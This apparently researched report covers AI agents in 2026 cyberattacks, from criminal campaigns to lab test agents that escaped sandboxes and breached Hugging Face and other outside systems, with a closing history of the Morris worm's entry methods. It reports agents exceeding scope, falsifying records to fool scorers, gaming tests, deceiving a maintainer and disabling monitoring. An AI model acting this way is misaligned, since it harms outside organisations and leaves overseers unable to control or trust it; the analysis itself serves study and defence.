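Defenders can search for flaws about as fast as attackers can, and probably faster with the source code, but they cannot yet repair them at that pace. An attacker can profit while failing on 92% of targets, but a defender usually has a person test an agent's change to a payroll server first, because getting one change in twelve wrong would be a serious problem. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to send its bug reports more slowly had already reached the limit of how fast they could make repairs. According to CyberScoop, an FBI official raised a similar concern, saying that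 the speed of discovery was forcing organisations to patch more often. The third premise therefore holds for repairs but is much weaker for defences already working when an attack arrives.

### The rise in exploited zero-days

Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025. For 2026, Otto reports about 11 a month before August and 22 in August. These counts alone don't show whether agents caused the increase.

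The earlier trend explains part of the increase. CrowdStrike recorded a 42% rise in zero-day exploitation from 2024 to 2025, before the strongest models were used for this work. Another 42% rise would take Google's count from eight a month to 11.4, almost exactly the level of early 2026. The two companies count differently, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it leaves August as the only month the trend doesn't explain.

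A single month is weak evidence, because zero-days do not arrive independently. One group may use several in a single campaign, and one investigation may uncover them all at once. If they did arrive independently, at an average of 11 a month, the chance of 22 or more would be about 1 in 450 in a given month and about 1 in 55 for at least one such month in eight months, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

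August had 11 more zero-days than the earlier level, and agents could be responsible for none, some or all of them. Help Net Security notes that total disclosures and exploits also nearly doubled between January and August, so the zero-day count may have risen for the same reasons. Defenders with AI tools may also be catching attacks they would have missed before.

The cases in this section contribute little to the count. exploit_agent uses n-days, as NDTV points out, and so did the PaperCut operator. The one zero-day exploit that Google has publicly tied to AI, the two-factor bypass from May, came from criminals who may well have directed the model throughout. Even if AI accounted for all of August's rise, that would not show that unattended agents were responsible, and experts working with a strong model seem a more likely cause.

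### The case for scepticism

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers are still using known vulnerabilities rather than entirely new techniques. Meyers takes a similar view of Vapor Panda. He says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that AI mostly adds speed and scale to existing methods, which an organisation with good round-the-clock monitoring can still detect. In another campaign, which Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks traced through session logs, an agent looked for vulnerabilities on its own but then downloaded public code to exploit them.

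Attackers also began shifting towards known flaws before most of these cases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of break-ins in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. These were mainly known flaws, and the figures cover only a subset of customers.

Known flaws are still enough to get into a firm whose next patch is three weeks away. The FBI finds ARTEX especially good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services, where an old method is most likely to work. The agents also sometimes go beyond stock techniques. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades in the field, was impressed by an attack on one large company in the Cairn campaign, where the agents found nothing wrong with the public application, searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and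 spent hours working out a subtle flaw in it.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that these attacks are easy to detect. Google says that these tools "trade stealth for velocity", and a burst of 48,000 requests is easy to notice. Agents also leave unusually complete records. Investigators recovered the low-skilled attacker's prompts, his agent's tool calls and the agent's running commentary from the machine he had used.

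But the publicly known cases overrepresent careless operators. Fagerland could watch the Cairn campaign because the attackers had left their control panels open to the internet. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and The Hacker News mentions another exposed server behind the attack on Perplexity. A careful operator might make much less noise. Noise also helps defenders only if someone acts on it in time, and the FBI warns that ARTEX's speed leaves them little opportunity to coordinate a response.

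Kelli Vanderlee, another Google analyst, expects the wider reach of these campaigns to make up for any fall in success rates. That is plausible for attackers who don't mind whom they hit. If an agent succeeds half as often but tries twice as many targets at half the cost per target, it breaks into the same number of systems for the same total cost. Trying more targets doesn't help a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry.

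The remaining objection, that people still direct these attacks, bears most directly on the labour argument. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in both Vapor Panda's campaign and a separate one against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, a person chose the targets and goals, and a model selected the commands to run. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points, as the GTG-1002 operators had done a year before. In one case he told the agents to look for Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's protection. In another he supplied a stolen directory from 2022 whose keys still worked, which the agents might never have obtained without him.

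### The missing comparison

Vapor Panda's steered agents attacked about 18 organisations a day, and the nearly unattended Cairn agents attacked at least 40. That is a little more than double, a much smaller difference than the one between 40 commands an hour and 1,500. The comparison is not a fair measure of how much removing the human extends an attack's reach, because ministries and defence companies are harder targets than online shops, and Vapor Panda may have stopped at 200 organisations because it had no more names on its list.

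The campaign against schools and universities allows another rough comparison of human and agent speed, this time within a single operation. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an agent, it completed its first survey of the machine in two minutes and mapped the wider network in about five hours. It took three to four days from there to gain full control. The comparison is limited because people and agents did different parts of the job, and nobody knows whether the attackers paused for lack of staff, as a precaution or for some other reason.

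A proper test would give the same agents the same targets with and without a person directing them, and would include defenders who respond to alerts. A third group, made up of people working without agents, would show how much of the change is due to the tools. The test would also measure losses, because a count of breaches gives a support page the same weight as a bank's customer records. Most reports on these campaigns offer little beyond that count.

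Investigators may already have some of the material needed to check whether intrusions with more human instructions went further or did more damage. Censys, a company that maps the internet, had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November, and the Vapor Panda transcripts mark the operator's messages as "human instruction". Investigators would need enough such transcripts, and they would have to account for operators' tendency to step in when an agent is stuck, which could make human help look useless even where it rescued the attack.

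## Agents that attack systems nobody assigned to them

The criminals and spies who used agents in 2026 wanted to break into someone's systems, even when they let the agent choose the victim. An agent can also attack an unassigned target, one that nobody wanted to harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Human-directed attacks do not carry this risk, except when someone mistypes an address. Their victims usually have something the attacker wants, such as money, secrets or a useful server, but an agent may attack an unassigned system that has none of these. It could attack a company called Dunmore Joinery because a file on the company's server had a promising name, or because it mistook the company for a fictional joinery called Dunmore that a tester had invented for an exercise. Worms also hit machines that nobody picked individually, but a person who releases one on purpose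 has decided to attack strangers.

Even a criminal's agents can attack targets he didn't assign. The PaperCut operator's agents, for example, entered servers in countries he had told them to avoid. But most known cases come from AI companies' own tests.

### Three sources of unassigned attacks

- **A wrong connection.** Somebody connects a test environment to the internet by mistake, and the agent attacks whatever it can reach.
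- **Forbidden means.** The agent has a permitted aim, such as passing a test, but pursues it in a way its owner would not allow.
- **Unclear limits.** The testers let the agent go online to download tools, say, without explaining what else it may do there.

The table sorts the main incidents of 2026 by these sources.

| Incident | Main source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, April to July | Wrong connection | Access to three organisations' systems |
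| Google's Gemini, May | Wrong connection | Access to three companies' systems |
| Meta's model, disclosed in August | Wrong connection | Access to one outside organisation's systems |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Forbidden means | Control of servers and theft of credentials |
| AISI's test of seven models, disclosed by August | Unclear limits | 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |
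| OpenAI's agent at an Australian Medicare portal, June | Too few public details to tell | Access to the portal |

The sources can overlap. OpenAI's test environment was also badly sealed, but it did have barriers, and the agents worked to defeat them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software so that it could decide which safeguards they would need. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program and a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag.

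OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. Agents running on an internal model carried out most of the attack. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on a message board, and some of the agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed this late that month, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, and the tests resumed.

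On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board to ask for help. The agents also left their test environment and got onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher into OpenAI to study the incident. They found that the agents had divided up the work, with one sending out hundreds of assignments.

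On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day the agents exploited two zero-days and began running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and collected more credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days, so accounts that give four days probably include the lead-up to the intrusion. Although the intrusion was deep, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

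Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off access on 13 July. Activity had already dropped because a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a source. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an autonomous agent system had driven the break-in "end to end".

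OpenAI's agents meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert led the company to investigate on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. It connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to OpenAI's later presentation, the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

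### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents were not trying to steal the test answers, because they already had them. Early reports had assumed that they were, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. An agent with an impossible task could not pass such a check honestly, so the agents looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped to learn how the scoring worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

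The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not contain. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

METR's conclusion about motive rests largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reflect everything that influenced their actions. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. Still, agents that were only looking for answers had little reason to continue for days after finding them. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver but also describes agents that continued for the reason METR gives, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

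The agents recognized that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One wrote that they were attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". Another stopped because the task did not cover harm to real systems, then resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, and over 90% of them joined in. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the test, so the 700 attackers were probably less than 4% of the total. Since agents that had spent time on the board were much more likely to attack, keeping agents from communicating might have prevented much of the harm, even if a few had still got onto the internet.

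### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta appear to have affected fewer servers and involved much less ingenuity, though the published details are mostly thin. *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a list of incidents in the newspaper Tribune Online, covers the Google case in one sentence. A misconfigured test environment let a Gemini model onto the internet in May 2026, where it guessed passwords and used exposed credentials to get into three companies' systems. These methods take little skill, so this kind of accident does not require a very capable model.

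Anthropic's models breached three organisations through a test environment that an outside firm had misconfigured. The incidents dated back to April, but the company disclosed them only on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. An agent that publishes hostile code in a library does not have to find its victims, since programmers may download the code themselves.

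Meta said in August that a model had hacked into an outside organisation during a security test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration and compared the case with those at other companies.

A misconfiguration explains how an agent reached a real company, but not why the agent attacked it. Suppose testers tell an agent that everything on its network is simulated, then accidentally connect that network to the internet. If the agent attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated, it has followed its instructions on false information, and fixing the connection solves the problem. If the agent works out that the company is real and attacks anyway, fixing the connection protects the company during that test but leaves the agent just as willing to attack others. The public accounts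 of the Google and Meta incidents do not include enough of the models' reasoning to show which happened.

### How often agents overstep their limits

Calculating how often something goes wrong requires a count of the runs without incident, and only a few tests have included one. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), the agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet.

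AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work roughly as a human attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But as OpenAI explains in its account of the test, nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet.

That omission is only a partial excuse. Some of the agents sent malicious files to real people, and one tried to get the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. Few human testers would think permission to download tools allowed them to do these things. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American. AISI called this sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without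 specific instructions to do so.

The average was 8%, but the rate differed greatly between the seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the ten runs in which a model overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If AISI divided all the runs evenly between the models, Mythos 5 had about 17 runs and overstepped in roughly half of them.

General monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute then began building tighter network controls and monitoring that should block an agent before it interferes with outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

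AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra took place entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's misuse filters off, an early version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities during outside evaluations.

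However, Socket quotes an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests differed and AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which require both skill and willingness to try. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding nearly every time, and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding about once in five attempts. The gap therefore doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined to overstep. But Astra did complete such attacks in a larger share of its runs, so a 0% result in one company test is weak evidence that it will never overstep.

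Reduced safeguards raise all these rates. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. If 700 attackers among 20,000 agents became seven, they might have been too few for the July intrusion to succeed. But OpenAI measured this reduction itself, on one benchmark, so the same factor can't be applied to AISI's 29.2%.

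A low rate can also produce many incidents if enough people use the model. At one serious overstep per 100,000 sessions, ten million sessions would include 100 of them.

The artificial tasks also affect the rates. ExploitGym tasks require an attack, which presumably makes further attacks seem less out of place, and some have no honest solution. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Simulation may raise the rates further, because an agent that guesses no real people are involved may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. That explanation is weaker for AISI's first test, which involved real people.

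### Agents with ordinary work to do

Many office workers ask agents for things that turn out to be impossible, such as a report from a database the agent cannot open, though few ask them to exploit software. An attack on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, suggests that agents can also overstep when given an impossible task.

RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May 2026 while its volunteers dealt with hundreds of hostile packages. Four months later, three researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many packages had "oai" in their name or author details. The packages also used the same tricks as agents that had misused some abandoned wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI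 Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating the researchers' report in mid-September.

Many of the packages were collecting public documents from British government websites, including some about the London borough of Southwark. Willison infers that the agents had a research task. If he and the researchers are right, agents that were supposed to look up council papers attacked a code library during that task and tried to steal its users' access keys. It is not clear whether they got any.

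The Medicare incident may be similar. Tribune Online describes it as an OpenAI research agent accessing an Australian government statistics portal in June. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cites a court complaint alleging that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month. Neither account describes the agent's assigned task.

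More recent cases from ordinary offices are milder. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that an engineer asked to check some software changes. The assistant needed one access key, but it read the whole file that held the key and sent the contents, including production passwords, to an outside AI service. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected all the settings stored in the computer's environment and exposed more passwords.

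The assistant did not attack anyone, and the story comes from NordLayer, which sells security products. One anecdote also cannot show how often this happens. But the assistant responded to a missing file much as the ExploitGym agents responded to an impossible task, by seeking more access than the work required.

### "Rogue AI" and "badly run test"

California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames the Hugging Face hack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

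A lot of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In May, people had also seen agents reach the internet, but nobody who understood what that meant had the job of stopping the tests.

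Better monitoring would have caught the agents sooner, but it would not have stopped them from trying to get out. They kept trying after OpenAI's repairs in early July removed their first message board. They also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI judged the incident as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend) as of security.

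The agents were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them, so "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had turned against people or formed some aim of their own. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning for falsifying records was always about fooling the automated scorer, never humans. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded the cheating.

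The badly run test therefore explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but does little to explain why they attacked it. This distinction affects what needs fixing. A sealed test environment protects outsiders only during the test. People buy agents to use the internet, email and company files, so after release much more depends on whether an agent stops at the limits of its task.

Sealing the environment has proved difficult. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites an early October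 disclosure, in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The main remedy proposed under the "badly run test" reading is less effective against an agent that can do this.

### Who answers for the attack

The victim of an unassigned attack first has to learn who was responsible, and the party best placed to tell them may not know. Hugging Face waited eight days after the cut-off for OpenAI's announcement. RubyGems waited four months, then learned who was responsible from outside researchers. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and said nothing.

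The first is at least plausible given the volume of records. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations by the start of October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A notice does not necessarily mean a break-in, since OpenAI said that in some cases its models had used internet access in unintended ways, which could include much milder conduct.

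The number of incidents is also disputed. California says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators of more than 80. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company gave little detail on dozens of the incidents. METR has called for outside investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, including the training behind them. The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI excluded the training, the safeguards and the company's response.

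Several state attorneys general had already demanded answers from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. California went further and sued on 16 November 2026. It makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems.
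- Its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it barely addresses the claim that OpenAI ran this test carelessly.

The central dispute is likely to be over what OpenAI could have foreseen. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the choice to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The observations from May made it quite predictable that agents would get onto the internet and do something their testers had not approved, although nobody could have predicted that they would pick Hugging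 Face in order to evade a check that did not exist. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

California's approach also avoids a difficulty with criminal law. Robert Morris was convicted over a worm he had released deliberately, whereas no person at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's servers. The state's claims concern how the company ran and described its tests, so they do not seem to require that anyone intended the break-in.

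The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, both parts of OpenAI. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face case, the total would be $88 million. The state has also asked for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for a court order, probably more important than the fines, that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

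Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in OpenAI's case because the company built the models, wrote the instructions and ran the test. In other cases, Tribune Online points out, it might fall on the developer, the infrastructure provider, the company using the agent or the person who gave it the task. In Anthropic's case, an outside firm had set up the faulty environment. In AISI's case, a government body had switched off one company's filters and left the limits vague. Most of the unsanctioned actions in that case came from another company's model.

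## The Morris worm: a program its author could not call back

Programs spread further than their makers intended long before agents existed. The Morris worm did this across the Internet in 1988, and nobody could order it to stop. About ten years earlier, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory had lost control of a harmless worm inside their own building, but they had included a way to shut it down.

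### The Xerox worms

The Xerox laboratory had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many of them only tested their own memory at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe using these idle machines to run a worm, a single computation spread across several computers. The part on each machine was called a segment. When a segment needed another machine, it went through the network addresses in order until a computer replied that it was idle, then sent that computer a copy of the program. The worm could not force its way in, because an Alto restarted over the network only if the program already running on it accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to disks, so users didn't have to worry about their files.

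One of these worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another took requests for wake-up calls and telephoned people at the right time. The segments regularly exchanged status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others looked for a machine to replace it.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When anyone restarted a machine, the memory test ran briefly before the worm took over and crashed the machine again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted in transit between machines, so that each new segment failed as soon as it started. The surviving segments never gained a working partner and kept searching for one. Some machines that might have been running the worm were in locked rooms.

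The researchers had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent a message that made every segment quit, and the worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. Nobody had been there to use the stop command during the night. The researchers later wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could automatically shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set limit.

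A worm could also grow when its code was intact. Suppose a worm has two segments, at opposite ends of a cable, and someone unplugs the device that joins the cable's two halves. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as dead and starts a replacement. When the halves are reconnected, the researchers have two worms instead of the one they wanted.

### How the Morris worm got in

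Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling on his appeal, he released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. It could infect only two kinds of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX, and only if they ran a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. Spafford's analysis describes four ways in:

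- **The finger service**, which told outsiders who was using a machine. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote nearby memory so that the machine ran the worm's instructions. This worked on a VAX but only crashed the service on a Sun.
- **The mail program, sendmail**, which had a testing mode that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Many vendors and administrators had left this mode switched on.
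- **Trusted logins.** Users could list other machines from which they could log in without a password. The worm looked for these lists and connected as if it were the user.
- **Guessed passwords.** Each machine kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses and looked for a match. It tried the user's name forwards and backwards, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly found more than half their passwords.

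Once it had access, the worm sent over a 99-line program, which the victim's machine compiled and ran. This program fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine, and the new copy began looking for targets.

The worm collected addresses from the infected machine's configuration files, network tables and mail-forwarding lists. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley) reports that it attacked gateways first, the machines that connect one network to another, then computers named in system files, and then random addresses on distant and local networks. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) points out that the copies did not share information about where they had already been. The worm needed no central list of targets, but its copies kept attacking the same machines.

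The worm also hid itself by taking the name of an ordinary Unix program, regularly replacing its running process with a fresh one, and deleting its files from the disk after reading them into memory. Seeley found nothing in it that would destroy or alter a user's files, and it did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris didn't want several copies on one machine, since they would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each copy was supposed to check for others. If two copies found each other, one of them, chosen at random, marked itself to quit. The marked copy still worked through part of the list of 432 passwords before quitting. One copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely.

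The Second Circuit describes the rule a little differently. In its account, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and copied itself anyway on every seventh "yes". Spafford's version is probably more accurate because it comes from the worm's code. In both versions, about one in seven attacks on an infected machine leaves another lasting copy.

Morris had the worm ignore a "yes" one time in seven because he was afraid that administrators would protect their machines with a fake copy that always gave that answer. He seems to have thought that this was rare enough to do no harm.

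The attacks on a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department show why it was not. Between midnight and 7:30 the next morning, the machine logged more than 225 attempts from machines at Cornell to infect it through the finger service, or about 30 an hour. The table shows what the rule would do to a machine attacked at that rate if every attempt succeeded.

| Time since the first attack | Copies that have arrived | Lasting copies expected |
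|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 4 |
| 4 hours 40 minutes | 140 | 20 |
| 7 hours 30 minutes | 225 | 32 |

Load, the standard measure of how busy a Unix machine is, is the average number of jobs waiting to run. Seeley says a load above 20 drastically slowed even a large VAX. If each lasting copy of the worm kept one job waiting, the machine would reach that load in under five hours, even without counting the copies that were due to quit but still guessing passwords.

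A smaller fraction would only have delayed the problem, because the number of copies keeps rising as long as attacks continue and some copies stay. With one lasting copy in 70, the machine would have had about three by morning but would still have reached 32 after roughly three days of attacks.

Morris expected restarts to remove copies of the worm, since administrators typically restarted machines every week or two. If a machine restarts weekly and can tolerate three lasting copies, it can take 21 attacks a week. At Chicago's rate, 21 attacks arrived in 42 minutes, and about 5,000 would have arrived in a week. According to the ruling, Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a machine that already had a copy. On these assumptions, he could have been wrong by a factor of 240.

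The overload also made itself worse, because two copies on a busy machine often failed to connect to each other, so neither quit. Orman adds that in some organisations every infected machine seemed to attack every other. Ten machines can attack one another in 90 ways and 100 machines in 9,900, so the larger organisation could have about 110 times as many attacks. A copy that survived for 12 hours cleared its record of which machines were infected or immune and began attacking them again.

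At the University of Utah, the computer science department's main machine normally had a load of between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. Thirty-two minutes after infection it had reached 5, and after 72 minutes it was at 16. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who worked there, killed all the copies, but the load was back to 27 within 21 minutes. He shut the machine down, and after it came back the load reached 37 even though he kept killing copies. (Spafford says that the load reached 100, but he seems to have confused it with the limit on processes.)

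In an ordinary program, a badly chosen number like Morris's would probably have slowed down one computer. A worm copies the mistake to every machine it reaches, and in this case the copies made one another's effects worse. Almost all the harm came from the resulting overload, since the worm contained nothing designed to cause damage.

### The response

The worm's start time is uncertain. Spafford reports that it was running at Cornell at about 17:00 Eastern time, possibly as a test. He says it infected a machine at the RAND Corporation in California at 18:30, while Seeley gives a time equivalent to 21:24. The gap is almost exactly the time difference between the coasts, so either Spafford or Seeley probably forgot to convert a time.

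The accounts agree that the worm reached the gateway at Berkeley at 22:04. Two staff members soon noticed the unusual load, and by 23:40 people at Berkeley had worked out two of the ways the worm broke in. At 5:54 on 3 November, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail. Teams at MIT and Berkeley translated the worm's machine code back into readable source code, finishing on the morning of 4 November.

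This was quick, given that nobody had seen the program before. Sending the results to other sites took much longer because the experts used the same overloaded network as the worm. The table tracks six messages from 3 November.

| Message | Sent or written | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm | 3:34 | Arrived almost two days later |
| Berkeley's warning and sendmail patch | 5:54 | Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read it until 8:18 because his machines were overloaded |
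| A Berkeley programmer's explanation of the finger attack | 8:07 | His colleagues did not read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's own warning | 8:18 | Reached the University of Maryland at 21:00 |
| Purdue's explanation of the finger attack | about 18:00 | Never left Purdue, because of a mail error |
| Berkeley's patches for both flaws | 19:19 | Arrived damaged, and many sites had no working copy until the next day |

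Many sites tried to protect themselves by disconnecting. SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines at noon. The US military cut the mail links between its network and the main research network at 11:30, when the worm had already been in an Army laboratory for nearly 12 hours, and did not restore them for almost a day.

A disconnected machine was safe from outside attacks, but it also could not receive the patches that would have made it safe to reconnect. If the worm was already inside a site, machines there could keep infecting one another after the site disconnected. Spafford writes that these quarantines hampered the spread of the fixes, and over three weeks later some sites were still offline because of doubts about their security. Disconnecting probably still helped sites that the worm had not reached, but no figures show by how much.

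At 14:50, Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines that had the new sendmail patch, presumably through one of its three other ways in. Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch did not give full protection, but had not announced this.

That evening Purdue confirmed a much simpler defence. The worm always tried to create a file called "sh" in a particular folder, so an administrator could block it by first creating a folder there with the same name. A human intruder would have chosen a different name, but the worm couldn't. It was as inflexible at the University of Pennsylvania, where it attacked machines 210 times in 12 hours and failed each time because none of them was vulnerable. Spafford thought a programmer could have adapted the finger attack to Sun computers within hours, but the worm couldn't do that itself. Once defenders had blocked its methods,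 it was no longer a threat, though stray copies kept attacking machines until early December.

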